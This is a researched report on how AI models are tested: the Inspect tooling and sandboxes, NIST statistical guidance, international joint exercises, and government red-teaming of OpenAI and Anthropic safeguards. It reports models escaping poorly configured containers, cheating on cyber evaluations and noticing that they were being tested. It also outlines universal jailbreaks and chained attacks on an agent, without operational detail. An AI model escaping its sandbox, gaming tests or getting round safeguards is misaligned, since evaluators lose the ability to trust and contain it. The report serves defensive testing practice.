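UK AISI says users can start with any layer. A small company should start with Evaluate and add Isolate as soon as its model can run commands. Connect becomes important once several employees or an outside tester share the system, because someone will eventually ask who ran a test and what it cost. Run can wait until the team outgrows its machines. A company that already serves its own model to customers will probably never need Scale, unless it wants to compare that model with very large ones from other developers.

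For Isolate, the company can use the sandboxing toolkit that UK AISI released in August 2025. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three ways to run a sandbox. Docker is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of containers, suits bigger and more complicated tests. Proxmox runs virtual machines, which imitate whole computers and isolate the model more strongly from the host computer.

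Testers following the toolkit's accompanying protocol consider three kinds of isolation: which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and what the model can reach over the network. The 50 defence exercises need a command line but no internet access, so Docker on a separate machine would be a reasonable start. Docker would be a poor choice for testing whether a model can attack other computers. UK AISI warns that a capable model may gain full control of its container, and its researchers have seen models escape from badly configured ones.

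UK AISI designed the Kubernetes add-on around its own systems and says other organisations may have to adopt some of its conventions or modify the add-on. A small company has little reason to do this work until it has more runs than one or two machines can handle.

### Who uses Inspect

Most of the evidence about who uses Inspect comes from UK AISI, which wants people to use it. METR is the best-supported case. In UK AISI's announcement of the Playbook, Mischa Spiegelmock, a METR engineer, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations and says METR has built its own cloud testing platform on top of it. METR also contributes code to the project.

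Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, retired its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect. It cited features that "would take us months to build ourselves", especially secure sandboxes for agents and tools for studying how models work. It now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. UK AISI also mentions other government users but doesn't name them.

The American centre, CAISI, has used at least part of Inspect. In August 2025, UK AISI said it had helped CAISI adopt the sandbox software for its own tests of AI agents. Those sandboxes are add-ons to Inspect, so CAISI was very probably running some of its tests on Inspect by then. But this is UK AISI's account, not CAISI's, and it doesn't include the number of tests. It also doesn't establish that CAISI would accept a company's Inspect files, so a company that wants to work with both institutes should ask before converting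 all its tests.

These examples give little support to the idea that organisations adopt institute methods because they expect legal duties. METR and Apollo are evaluators, so they would not face a developer's obligations, and Apollo's stated reason was that Inspect saved it months of work. Developers could adopt Inspect for the same reason. A company that converts its tests would find it easier to comply with a later rule requiring reproducible results, but it would benefit even without such a rule.

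### Shared bugs, weak exercises and leaked questions

If a company, UK AISI and METR all run a test on Inspect and get the same score, a bug in Inspect could have made all three scores wrong. UK AISI's changelog for Inspect includes a fix to stop agents' commands from bypassing the transcript record, and another for a function that left out some samples when reading a log. Two testers using a version with either bug could have agreed on the basis of incomplete records.

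Shared software also makes errors easier to find and fix. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, and many more people look for its bugs than would if a company wrote its own software. A correction reaches every user who updates. Each log records the software version, so testers can work out which old results a bug may have affected.

The company in the example can also check the conversion against its old test code. It should run each of the 40 exercises several times in both systems, with the same model and settings, and compare the results exercise by exercise. If the model almost always passes an exercise in one system and fails it in the other, the company has probably made a mistake in the conversion or found a bug.

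A bigger worry is that a test can run on Inspect without errors and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the setup script accidentally leaves the answer key on the server. A model that opens the file will get the right account name without investigating the break-in, and Inspect will record a pass. Experienced testers have this problem too. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

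An earlier edition of UK AISI's *Inspect* guide describes a feature that lets a person attempt the same task as the model. The company could ask a few experienced system administrators to try the exercises. If they can't solve one, its instructions or answer key may be wrong, and if they find a shortcut, a model may find it too. Staff should then read a sample of the model's transcripts, including those of successful runs, and mark any faulty ones as invalid, giving a reason. These checks don't guarantee that the exercises reflect real defensive work, so the company still needs to explain why finding an intruder's account on a small office server is relevant to protecting a hospital or a bank.

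Public tests also go out of date in a way that is hard to notice. UK AISI's catalogue of ready-made evaluations includes APPS, a collection of 5,000 programming problems that anyone can download. A model trained on those problems may reproduce memorized answers. Public tests are therefore weak evidence of a new model's abilities, but they are still useful for checking that a company has installed Inspect correctly, since it can compare its scores with other people's.

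The usual answer is a held-out test set, questions that the testers never publish. UK AISI did this in March 2026 with SandboxEscapeBench, an Inspect test of whether models can break out of their containers. It published scenarios based on known kinds of weakness and kept a private set for its own evaluations. Outsiders can study the public scenarios and run them on their own models, but they have to trust UK AISI about the private ones.

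The company wrote the 40 exercises and trained the model, so although the exercises are unpublished, they could have got into the training data, even by accident. The institute can check for this by writing perhaps ten new exercises in the same format and keeping them from the company. If the model does much worse on the new exercises, it may have learned the company's, although the new ones might also be harder.

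Keeping exercises secret gets harder once testing begins. When an institute sends its private exercises to a model on the company's servers, the company could save them and use them for training. The two sides should agree beforehand that the company will do neither. The company needs the same protection for its own exercises if the institute wants to run them on a rival's model, because the rival's servers will receive every exercise.

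## NIST guidance and international joint exercises: making results comparable

Two testers can run the same test on the same model and still get scores that can't be fairly compared. One may have let the model use ten times as much computation, or run so few tasks that the difference is due to luck. In 2026, the American centre published guidance on running such tests and on the statistics behind them. An international network of government institutes, which had already held three joint testing exercises, built on that guidance in July.

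### What NIST asks evaluators to do

The main American document is NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring many models, and in an automated evaluation a program or another model does the grading. CAISI released a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and reflect CAISI's experience of testing models with American developers. NIST wrote them mainly for technical staff, but it also asked for comments from procurement specialists and others who read test reports.

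NIST's draft of AI 800-2 has three parts: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft and adds advice for outside testers. The network has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union. Its July guidance still linked to the draft version of AI 800-2.

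Before testing, evaluators should write down why they are running the test, which ability it measures and what it leaves out. The ability should be narrow enough to test, such as "finding the account an intruder used on a small office server" rather than "cyber skill". A narrow definition also limits what a company can claim afterwards. Evaluators should then check whether the benchmark is too easy or too hard to distinguish between the models, and whether the models may have seen the questions in training. Where possible, they should read the questions themselves.

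The network takes three principles of test design from NIST. Results should be comparable across models, the test should resemble real use as far as is practical, and testers should weigh thoroughness against cost. Comparable results require the same grading for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the goal is to measure what each model can do. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, and the second model's low score would then reveal little about its ability. If a company wants to know which model works better with the prompt its customers will use, it should keep the prompt and settings the same.

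The network advises evaluators to start with small runs to catch bugs, and to label every log as a debugging, development or final run. Without labels, someone may later mistake a trial run for the final result, or a company may report the best of several runs without saying so.

NIST's second document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), covers how to analyze evaluation results. NIST published it as a final report in February 2026. It says evaluators should define which kind of accuracy they are measuring, disclose the assumptions behind their calculations and choose a method that correctly estimates the uncertainty in that measure.

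AI 800-2 and the network's guidance both focus on automated tests, and the network explicitly excludes safeguard red-teaming and uplift studies. On 24 November 2026, NIST released SP 2400-801, a first draft on measuring uplift, with comments open until 22 February. It announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". NIST also took comments until 6 October on TEVV-Athlon, a draft evaluation framework. A company that bases its procedures on any of these drafts will probably have to revise those procedures.

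### How uncertain is one score?

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A rough 95% range extends two standard errors either way, so the model's true score could plausibly be from 30% to 50%.

This calculation treats the 100 tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. NIST uses "generalized accuracy" for performance across the larger pool and "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set of questions. A company that wants to know whether an update broke anything on its standard checks needs only benchmark accuracy. To tell a hospital that the model is good at investigating break-ins, the company needs generalized accuracy, because the hospital's next break-in won't be one of the 100 tasks.

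Benchmark accuracy has smaller error bars than generalized accuracy because they don't have to account for the choice of questions. NIST illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If testers don't state which measure they used, one could report that model B beat model A while another reports no clear difference, and their reports would appear to conflict even though both could be right.

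### Comparing two models

Suppose model A solves 40% of its tasks and model B solves 50%, each on a separate sample of 100. The standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 5.0²), or about 7 points, so the ten-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two. The 95% range for the gap runs from roughly 4 points in A's favour to 24 in B's, so the test hasn't established that B is better.

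If both models attempted the same 100 tasks, the company can get more out of the results by comparing them task by task. Suppose they turned out like this:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 38 tasks | 2 tasks |
| A fails | 12 tasks | 48 tasks |

The 86 tasks on which the models agree don't help separate them. Of the other 14, B won 12 and A won two. The standard error of the difference is now √(14 − 10²/100) / 100, or 3.6 points, so the same ten-point gap is 2.8 standard errors. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about once in 80 tests.

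Pairing helps here because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. If B had won 35 tasks and A had won 25, the scores would still be 50% and 40%, but the standard error would be 7.7 points and the gap would remain unproven. Because the two percentages are the same in both cases, a company needs the result for every task to tell the cases apart. That is a good reason to ask an institute for those results and to offer its own.

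The institutes' 2024 test of o1 shows how much comparing models task by task can change the result. On the 40 Cybench tasks, o1 solved 45% and the upgraded Claude solved 35%, with standard errors of 8.0 and 7.6 points. If the scores are treated as independent, they differ by only 0.9 standard errors. But o1 solved everything Claude did and four more tasks, so the paired standard error is about 4.7 points and the gap rises to 2.1 standard errors. That gap still rests on only four tasks. If each of the four had been equally likely to go to either model, one of the models would have won all four one time in eight. o1 may well have been better, but 40 tasks were too few to be confident.

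A company can avoid this problem by calculating beforehand how many tasks it needs, which statisticians call a power analysis. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 40% and 50%, it would need about 385 separate tasks for each model. With pairing, it could need far fewer, depending on how often the models disagree.

### More runs or more tasks?

Few companies have 385 good exercises, and rerunning existing ones is much cheaper than writing new ones. For example, the company with 40 scored cyber-defence exercises ran each one five times. Its model solved 12 exercises every time, 20 only once and eight never, for an average success rate of 40%.

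The correct way to calculate the standard error is to average the five runs of each exercise and treat the 40 averages as the data, which gives 6.4 points. If the company counted the 200 runs as 200 tasks, it would get 3.5 points, just over half the correct figure. This understates the error because five attempts at one exercise provide much less information about other exercises than attempts at five different ones.

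Running each exercise once would have given an uncertainty of about 7.7 points, so the repeats helped. But even unlimited repeats would reduce it only to about 6 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having just 40 exercises. Spreading the same 200 runs across 200 different exercises would have reduced it to 3.5 points.

Repeated runs are much more useful for measuring benchmark accuracy. If the company only cares about these 40 exercises, the standard error is already about 2.2 points, and running each exercise 20 times would halve it.

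They also show how reliable a model is. A model that always solves the same 40% of exercises has the same average as one that solves each exercise 40% of the time, but a customer could plan around the first and would have to check all of the second one's work. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) raised this subject with CAISI and presented Princeton researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents as directly relevant to the draft.

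NIST found a similar contrast between two sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Models averaged about 83% on both. On word problems about simple tables, their results were fairly consistent when a question was repeated but varied more between questions. On logic problems, they more often got the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A tester with money for more runs would do better to write new table questions than to repeat the existing ones, but could reasonably repeat the logic questions.

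NIST separates these two kinds of variation with a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the ability of the language model being tested and the difficulty of the question, and the statistician estimates abilities and difficulties together from the full set of results. NIST tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and in many cases the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It also exposed possible problems with the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

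The method relies on more assumptions than a simple average, although evaluators can check some of them. UK AISI has released a related statistical tool, HiBayES. A company with two models and 40 exercises can probably manage with averages and a paired comparison. More elaborate methods become worthwhile when a company has many models, languages or types of task.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) warns in its subtitle that more tasks won't solve everything. If one of two models being compared had better agent software, adding a thousand tasks would make the results more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

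### Elicitation and computing budgets

Error bars don't include differences in how much effort testers put into elicitation. The network describes elicitation as an experiment in which testers change the prompt or a setting and record what they changed, why, and how it affected the score. They also record the settings they rejected, so readers can judge whether the model got a fair test.

The network calls tuning on the scored tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Drawing on an elicitation protocol from UK AISI, it recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets:

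- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, for trying things by hand;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for choosing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is finished.

With a small benchmark, this division makes the score much less precise. If a company has 100 tasks and keeps 25 for the final score, the standard error on a score of 40% doubles to 9.8 percentage points. With 50 cyber-defence exercises, it would keep about 12, and the standard error would be 14 points, making the score almost useless. The network acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tuning tasks usually matters more. The company's decision to tune on 10 exercises and score on 40 is therefore defensible, though it should explain the choice in its report.

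Computing budgets can cause even bigger disagreements. UK AISI and Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks.

UK AISI found that token caps also affect how fast the frontier seems to move. For example, suppose last year's model solves 30% of tasks with a budget of one million tokens and 32% with ten million, while this year's solves 40% and 55%. A tester using the smaller budget would report an improvement of 10 percentage points in a year, while a tester using the larger one would report 23. This difference comes from the budgets rather than from an arithmetic error, so adding more tasks would not remove it.

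The company should therefore report its score at several token budgets. It can run every task once at the largest budget, record how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded, and count how many tasks the model would have solved with any smaller budget. This works as long as the model doesn't know its budget, since it might plan differently with fewer tokens. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the company has found only a lower bound on the model's ability.

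Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering, needs the same treatment. Higher effort generally costs more and improves scores, particularly in subjects like advanced mathematics. If a company tests a model at the lowest effort setting but sells access to the highest, its test results understate the product's capabilities.

Testers can save some of this money by stopping early, but the stopping rule matters. Suppose a company compares two equally good models, checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the gap reaches two standard errors. It will wrongly announce a winner about 14% of the time, instead of the 5% expected from a single check at the end. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop, which keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise or stable enough. Stopping because the estimate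 is precise is much safer than stopping because the result is favorable. Even so, a company should set a minimum number of runs, because a model that succeeds on its first three attempts can look perfectly reliable.

### Three joint exercises

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested how well they could run the same evaluation before they wrote any guidance together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first pilot in November 2024, using one foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses) to work out how international testing should be done. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a "proof-of-concept".

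The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part.

The third joint exercise moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. In July 2025, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* announced that the same eight countries and the European Commission had worked on aligning how they test agents. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The Commission's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to its *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

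Agents are harder to compare across countries than chatbots because more can differ between two tests. The network points to the agent's software, its reliability and the set-up of its sandbox as added complications. An agent also takes many steps, so one different choice early on can lead to a completely different run.

Results are also harder to compare when institutes test in different languages. Suppose an agent that answers customers' emails gives away a home address in the French version of a test but not in the Japanese version. The model may be less likely to disclose addresses in Japanese. But the French translation may also have made the request sound more official, or the grader may have missed a Japanese address. To check the grading, the two institutes could have both graders, and people who read the language, score the same transcripts. If the graders disagree, the difference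 in results may come from the grading rather than the model.

The network warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example because one limits how much text the model can handle or stores its weights less precisely to save memory. Answers can also vary even when testers set the model's randomness to zero, partly because of how the provider groups requests. The network suggests running a few exploratory tasks first and comparing the scores with the developer's or other published results. A large discrepancy is a reason to investigate the set-up before running the full test.

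The United States helped lead the first exercise but isn't among the participants named for the other two, so a company that adopts a method from the 2025 exercises would need to check with CAISI before assuming that it uses the method too. The United States did remain in the network. NIST reports that CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025 and drew on its own testing experience there. CAISI also promised to keep advocating for American interests in the network.

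### What the institutes agree on

Members at the San Diego meeting agreed on eight points, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out in February 2026. Most of them concern reporting. Evaluators should state their objectives in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, include uncertainty estimates, and present headline findings that non-specialists can understand. The remaining points cover checking results for faults, matching the model's settings to the purpose of the test, and considering other languages and cultures.

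The requirement to report each evaluation separately rules out averaging the results of cyber, biology and persuasion tests into one "safety score", which could hide a dangerous result behind two harmless ones.

The members also left five questions open. In July, three national institutes published their own answers, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises:

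| Open question in February | Answer from one member in July |
|---|---|
| What should evaluators prioritise? | France: decide first what decision the test will inform, start with light tests and go deeper if they find something |
| What should evaluators share? | Canada: as much as possible about aims and methods, but not dangerous datasets or details of jailbreaks |
| How should evaluators test a whole system? | Singapore: build realistic environments and judge how the system reached its result as well as the result |
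| Should every test start from a theory of how harm would occur? | None |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None |

The French answer is probably the most useful to a small company, but the network's July guidance still leaves open what poorly funded evaluators should do first and whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. A company therefore can't yet tell an institute that it has met an agreed minimum.

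There are also few signs that following the guidance satisfies any legal duty. NIST's practices are voluntary, and the network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators running existing tests, not for developers writing their own. But the network notes that the European Union's code of practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and internally and externally valid. Good records would help a company show that its evaluations meet these requirements, which supports the pre-compliance claim, at least for record-keeping.

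The institutes expect to ask for more. The network plans to work next on best practice for agents. UK AISI's October 2026 post, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, describes the practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry to develop them. A company that wants a say in those practices should get involved before they are finished.

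### What to put in the report

There is no agreed template, so a company has to design its own report. The fields below combine the network's guidance with the points above. The entries are invented and continue the example of the 40 cyber-defence exercises.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Main finding in plain words | The model succeeded in two runs out of five, and often failed exercises it had solved before |
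| Purpose and decision | To decide whether to sell the model to small firms for investigating break-ins |
| Ability tested, and what the test leaves out | Investigating and repairing one office server; no large networks or live attackers |
| Exercises: source, version, number and division | 50 unpublished exercises, version 1.2.0; ten for tuning and 40 for scoring, because a smaller scoring set would be too imprecise |
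| Possible exposure in training | Company searched its training data for the exercises and found none |
| Model: exact version, provider and serving details | Release candidate of 3 November, on the company's own servers at full precision |
| Safeguards | On; testers made no attempt to bypass them |
| Agent, tools and sandbox | Inspect's built-in agent; command line and Python; no internet |
| Elicitation: what testers tried, kept and rejected | Six prompts on the ten tuning exercises; full list attached, with scores |
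| Computing budget, and runs that hit a limit | High reasoning effort; $2 a run; 18 of 200 runs reached the limit, and repeats at $4 solved three more |
| Number of runs and how the score combines them | Five per exercise; average of all runs |
| Grading, and how people checked it | Exact match for account names, a script for repairs; two employees checked 30 results by hand |
| Score, type of accuracy and uncertainty | 40%, generalized accuracy, standard error 6.4 points |
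| Comparison | Previous model on the same 40 exercises, with results for each one |
| Faults, cheating and signs that the model recognised the test | Staff read 60 transcripts and excluded none; in two runs the model remarked that it might be in a test |
| Code version and logs | Saved version of the code named in each log; full logs kept for the institute |
| What the company withheld, and why | Scored exercises and answers, to keep them out of training data |

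## Government red-teaming of safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic

The international network's guidance leaves out safeguard red-teaming. The best public examples of governments red-teaming safeguards come from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 12 September 2025, both companies published accounts of how CAISI and UK AISI had attacked their safeguards over several months: OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The work was voluntary. When the American institute signed its first agreements with the two companies in 2024, NIST had already announced that it would work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements.

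### What the institutes tested

CAISI looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. It studied an early version, then attacked the released product in July 2025 and found two flaws. A skilled attacker could have used them to take over the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless because of other protections, but then combined them with an attack on the AI model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

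From May 2025, UK AISI tried to get forbidden help with biological weapons out of ChatGPT Agent and, later, GPT-5. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that defeat the safeguards on nearly any forbidden request. At Anthropic, both institutes attacked Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen what users ask Claude and what it answers.

| | OpenAI's biological safeguards | Anthropic's classifiers |
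|---|---|---|
| Models or products | ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 | Several, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Versions supplied | Prototype safeguards, helpful-only models, custom set-ups | Prototype safeguards, models from unprotected to fully protected |
| Inside information | Safeguard details, misuse policy, the monitor's written reasoning | Safeguard designs, known weaknesses, detailed policy, live classifier scores |
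| Account bans | Off for UK AISI | Not disclosed |
| Contact | Roughly weekly meetings | Daily channels in critical phases |
| Weaknesses reported | More than a dozen reports | "A range", with no count |
| Time to fix | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Testers who can see how a filter scores each attempt will improve their attacks much faster than real attackers, who don't have this access. Testers are also exempt from bans, so they don't waste days opening new accounts. A successful attack therefore proves that a weakness exists, but not that a real attacker could easily find it. According to OpenAI, universal attacks on the full system eventually required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing.

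OpenAI gave a smaller count in its system card for ChatGPT Agent, a public report on the product's testing and safeguards. The company listed seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and said it had patched them all. The larger figure covers a longer period and other problems, such as settings that let harmful material pass without triggering the filters.

Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but after one universal jailbreak it redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of attack. A company that promises to close every report within a day may be tempted to patch the reported example instead of fixing the underlying problem.

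OpenAI and Anthropic both said the tests had made their products more secure, and OpenAI also needed evidence under its own safety framework that its biological safeguards were good enough for launch. Neither company said it was preparing for a legal duty, so this is at best weak support for the pre-compliance claim.

### A procedure for a smaller company

Suppose the company with the cyber-defence exercises now wants an institute to attack its safeguards. It could adapt the two collaborations into six steps.

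1. *Agree on the policy line.* The model may explain how an intruder entered a customer's server and repair the damage, but it may not produce a working attack on somebody else's. The company should give the testers a set of forbidden requests and some borderline ones, with the answers it would accept. OpenAI's own expert red-teamers sent in 16 submissions that scored above its risk thresholds, and OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

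2. *Open a secure reporting channel.* A good report is also a set of instructions for misuse, so only named staff should be able to read it. Each report needs a unique ID, the exact version and settings, and a transcript that lets the company reproduce the result.

3. *Grade the severity.* The company might call a weakness critical if one technique works on most forbidden requests without setting off a warning, serious if it works but sets off many warnings, and minor if it gets past only one layer of several. It should also ask what an attacker could do by combining weaknesses. CAISI's two flaws in ChatGPT Agent looked harmless until its staff did this.

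4. *Fix the weakness.* OpenAI's staff may first reproduce the attack and confirm that the automatic systems missed it. They then patch those systems, update the policy and tests, and consider whether to retrain the model. The problem may also lie in the product's settings or in how staff enforce the rules.

5. *Retest.* The institute should repeat the old attack, try variations and then spend fresh time looking for new ones. The company should check that honest customers can still work. On a deliberately hard test set, OpenAI's biology monitor caught 84% of the content it was meant to catch, but about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. A firm selling to network defenders could lose customers at that rate.

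6. *Decide what to publish.* OpenAI keeps its full safeguards report internal and publishes a summary without details that would help attackers. A useful summary would still include the version, the testers' access and hours, the number of weaknesses at each grade, and how many fixes the institute confirmed.

Companies can easily run out of time for retesting before a launch. In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that the final set-up blocked every confirmed high-severity jailbreak from its separate external campaigns. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't replace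 the missing retest. A company should reserve several days for retesting and check beforehand that the institute has the version it plans to release.

A successful retest doesn't show how hard it would be to find new weaknesses. The LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that this was unclear after OpenAI fixed the weaknesses its testers had found. To measure this difficulty, testers have to record how long they spend on each new attack, including the ones that fail.

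### How a test result becomes evidence

Before the 2025 collaborations, UK AISI had published a method for organising such evidence, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Under this method, developers first state which actions the safeguards must prevent, and by whom. They then describe the safeguards, which may block harmful answers, keep dangerous users out or maintain the other protections over time. Next they collect evidence, which outsiders either produce or review, and plan regular reassessments. Finally, they decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient and write down why. A template turns these steps into questions for a company to answer.

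The written justification can be a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a British defence standard in defining this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A company can use capability evaluations to argue that its model can't do anything dangerous. If the model does have dangerous capabilities, the company has to show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

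*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for an imaginary developer. UK AISI staff wrote it with researchers from Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. Its main claim is that the developer's assistant doesn't raise the risk of large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. That claim rests on smaller ones that can be checked, including that the test requests represent what attackers would ask, that the red team is more skilled than the attackers, and that the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in the product.

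The red team's main result is a curve showing how many harmful requests each member got answered after a given time. Graders score each answer from zero (no help) to one (as helpful as the unprotected model), which is one reason the institutes need a helpful-only version. The developer then converts time into risk:

extra risk per year = a × D × ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, and *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. Their chance of success is *p_none* without the assistant, *p_pre* with the unprotected assistant, and *p_post* with the protected one. If the red team finds that the safeguards add *e* weeks to a job that takes *w* weeks with the unprotected assistant, then p_post(w + e) = p_pre(w).

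Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack and each gives up after 30 weeks. Their chance of success is 0.1% without the assistant and 0.5% with an assistant that has no safeguards. The red team finds that getting around the safeguards would take 10 of the 30 weeks. That leaves 20 weeks of useful work, which gives a 0.2% chance of success.

| | Expected successes a year | Added by the assistant |
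|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.02 | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Protected assistant | 0.04 | 0.02 |

If the company's limit is 0.03 extra successes a year, it can release the protected assistant but not the unprotected one. But this result depends heavily on guesses about attackers. With 40 attempts a year instead of 20, the protected assistant would add 0.04 successes and exceed the limit, even though the red team's finding hadn't changed. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

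The calculation also accounts for red-teamers' exemption from bans. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to get a replacement account, which a separate team measures. A company that exempts an institute's accounts should therefore keep recording the bans it would have imposed.

A universal jailbreak posted online would make evading safeguards almost effortless. Risk would still take time to rise, because attackers need time to do the rest of the work. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that always responded within one month would be in time. Both periods are only illustrations. Clymer and colleagues warn that this argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, or when the harm comes quickly. Some cyber attacks fit that description, so the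 company in the example might have to restrict access within hours.

Their attackers are also novices with less than $30,000. A company worried about criminal gangs or foreign governments would need a stronger red team and different estimates. It would also need to keep testing after release, because new users will try things the red team didn't.

### Reports from outsiders

Some of those users will find weaknesses and want to report them. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) worked with UK AISI on adapting software companies' methods for handling such reports to AI. Their advice covers bounty programmes, which pay for reports, and disclosure programmes more generally. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, a company should define the scope clearly, address known weaknesses before inviting more reports,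 and make reports easy to track and reproduce.

The two bodies also warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't make a model safe. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they think a company needs mature security and disclosure processes before it starts one, or it may mishandle the reports. A small company could start with NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, which covers the essentials for organisations of any size, and add a bounty once it can keep up with unpaid reports.

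Many AI companies haven't got that far. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) argued that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tested ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI, so he knows the problem as a tester but also has a professional interest in it.

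The NCSC and UK AISI left several questions open, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, and how companies should cooperate when one attack works on several models. An institute that tests rival companies may be the first to notice such an attack, so its agreement with each company should specify whether and how soon it may warn the others.

### Dependence on voluntary access

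A company might withhold its next model from an institute that embarrasses it, which gives the institute a reason to soften its findings. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to have no improper incentives, such as shares in the developer. An institute that needs the developer's permission to test its models has a similar conflict of interest. In *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI*, Schwartz raised a related worry about the original American agreement, that OpenAI's lobbying for favourable rules could undermine the institute's purpose.

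The September 2025 announcements give some grounds for concern. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* praised the companies' openness and referred readers to their posts for the findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also referred readers to the posts for details. Readers therefore got the results the companies chose to share, and in Anthropic's case they couldn't tell how many weaknesses the institutes had found.

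Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the institutes have delivered plenty of bad news. UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in an afternoon and did not confirm that the fix worked. Its December 2025 report found that every system it had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass (UKTN, *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds*, 2025). The companies also want candid findings in private, since they can't fix weaknesses they don't know about.

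This is a good answer to the charge that the institutes hide serious problems from developers. It is less convincing about what they tell the public, because outsiders can't count unpublished findings, and the details of the GPT-5.5 test appeared in OpenAI's own system card. A company can reduce the doubt by agreeing before the test that the institute may publish basic facts whatever the result: the version tested, the hours spent, the number of serious weaknesses found and whether the institute confirmed the fixes. The agreement could allow a delay of, say, 90 days for repairs, but give the company no veto.

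## The July 2026 testing incident: containment and review of test runs

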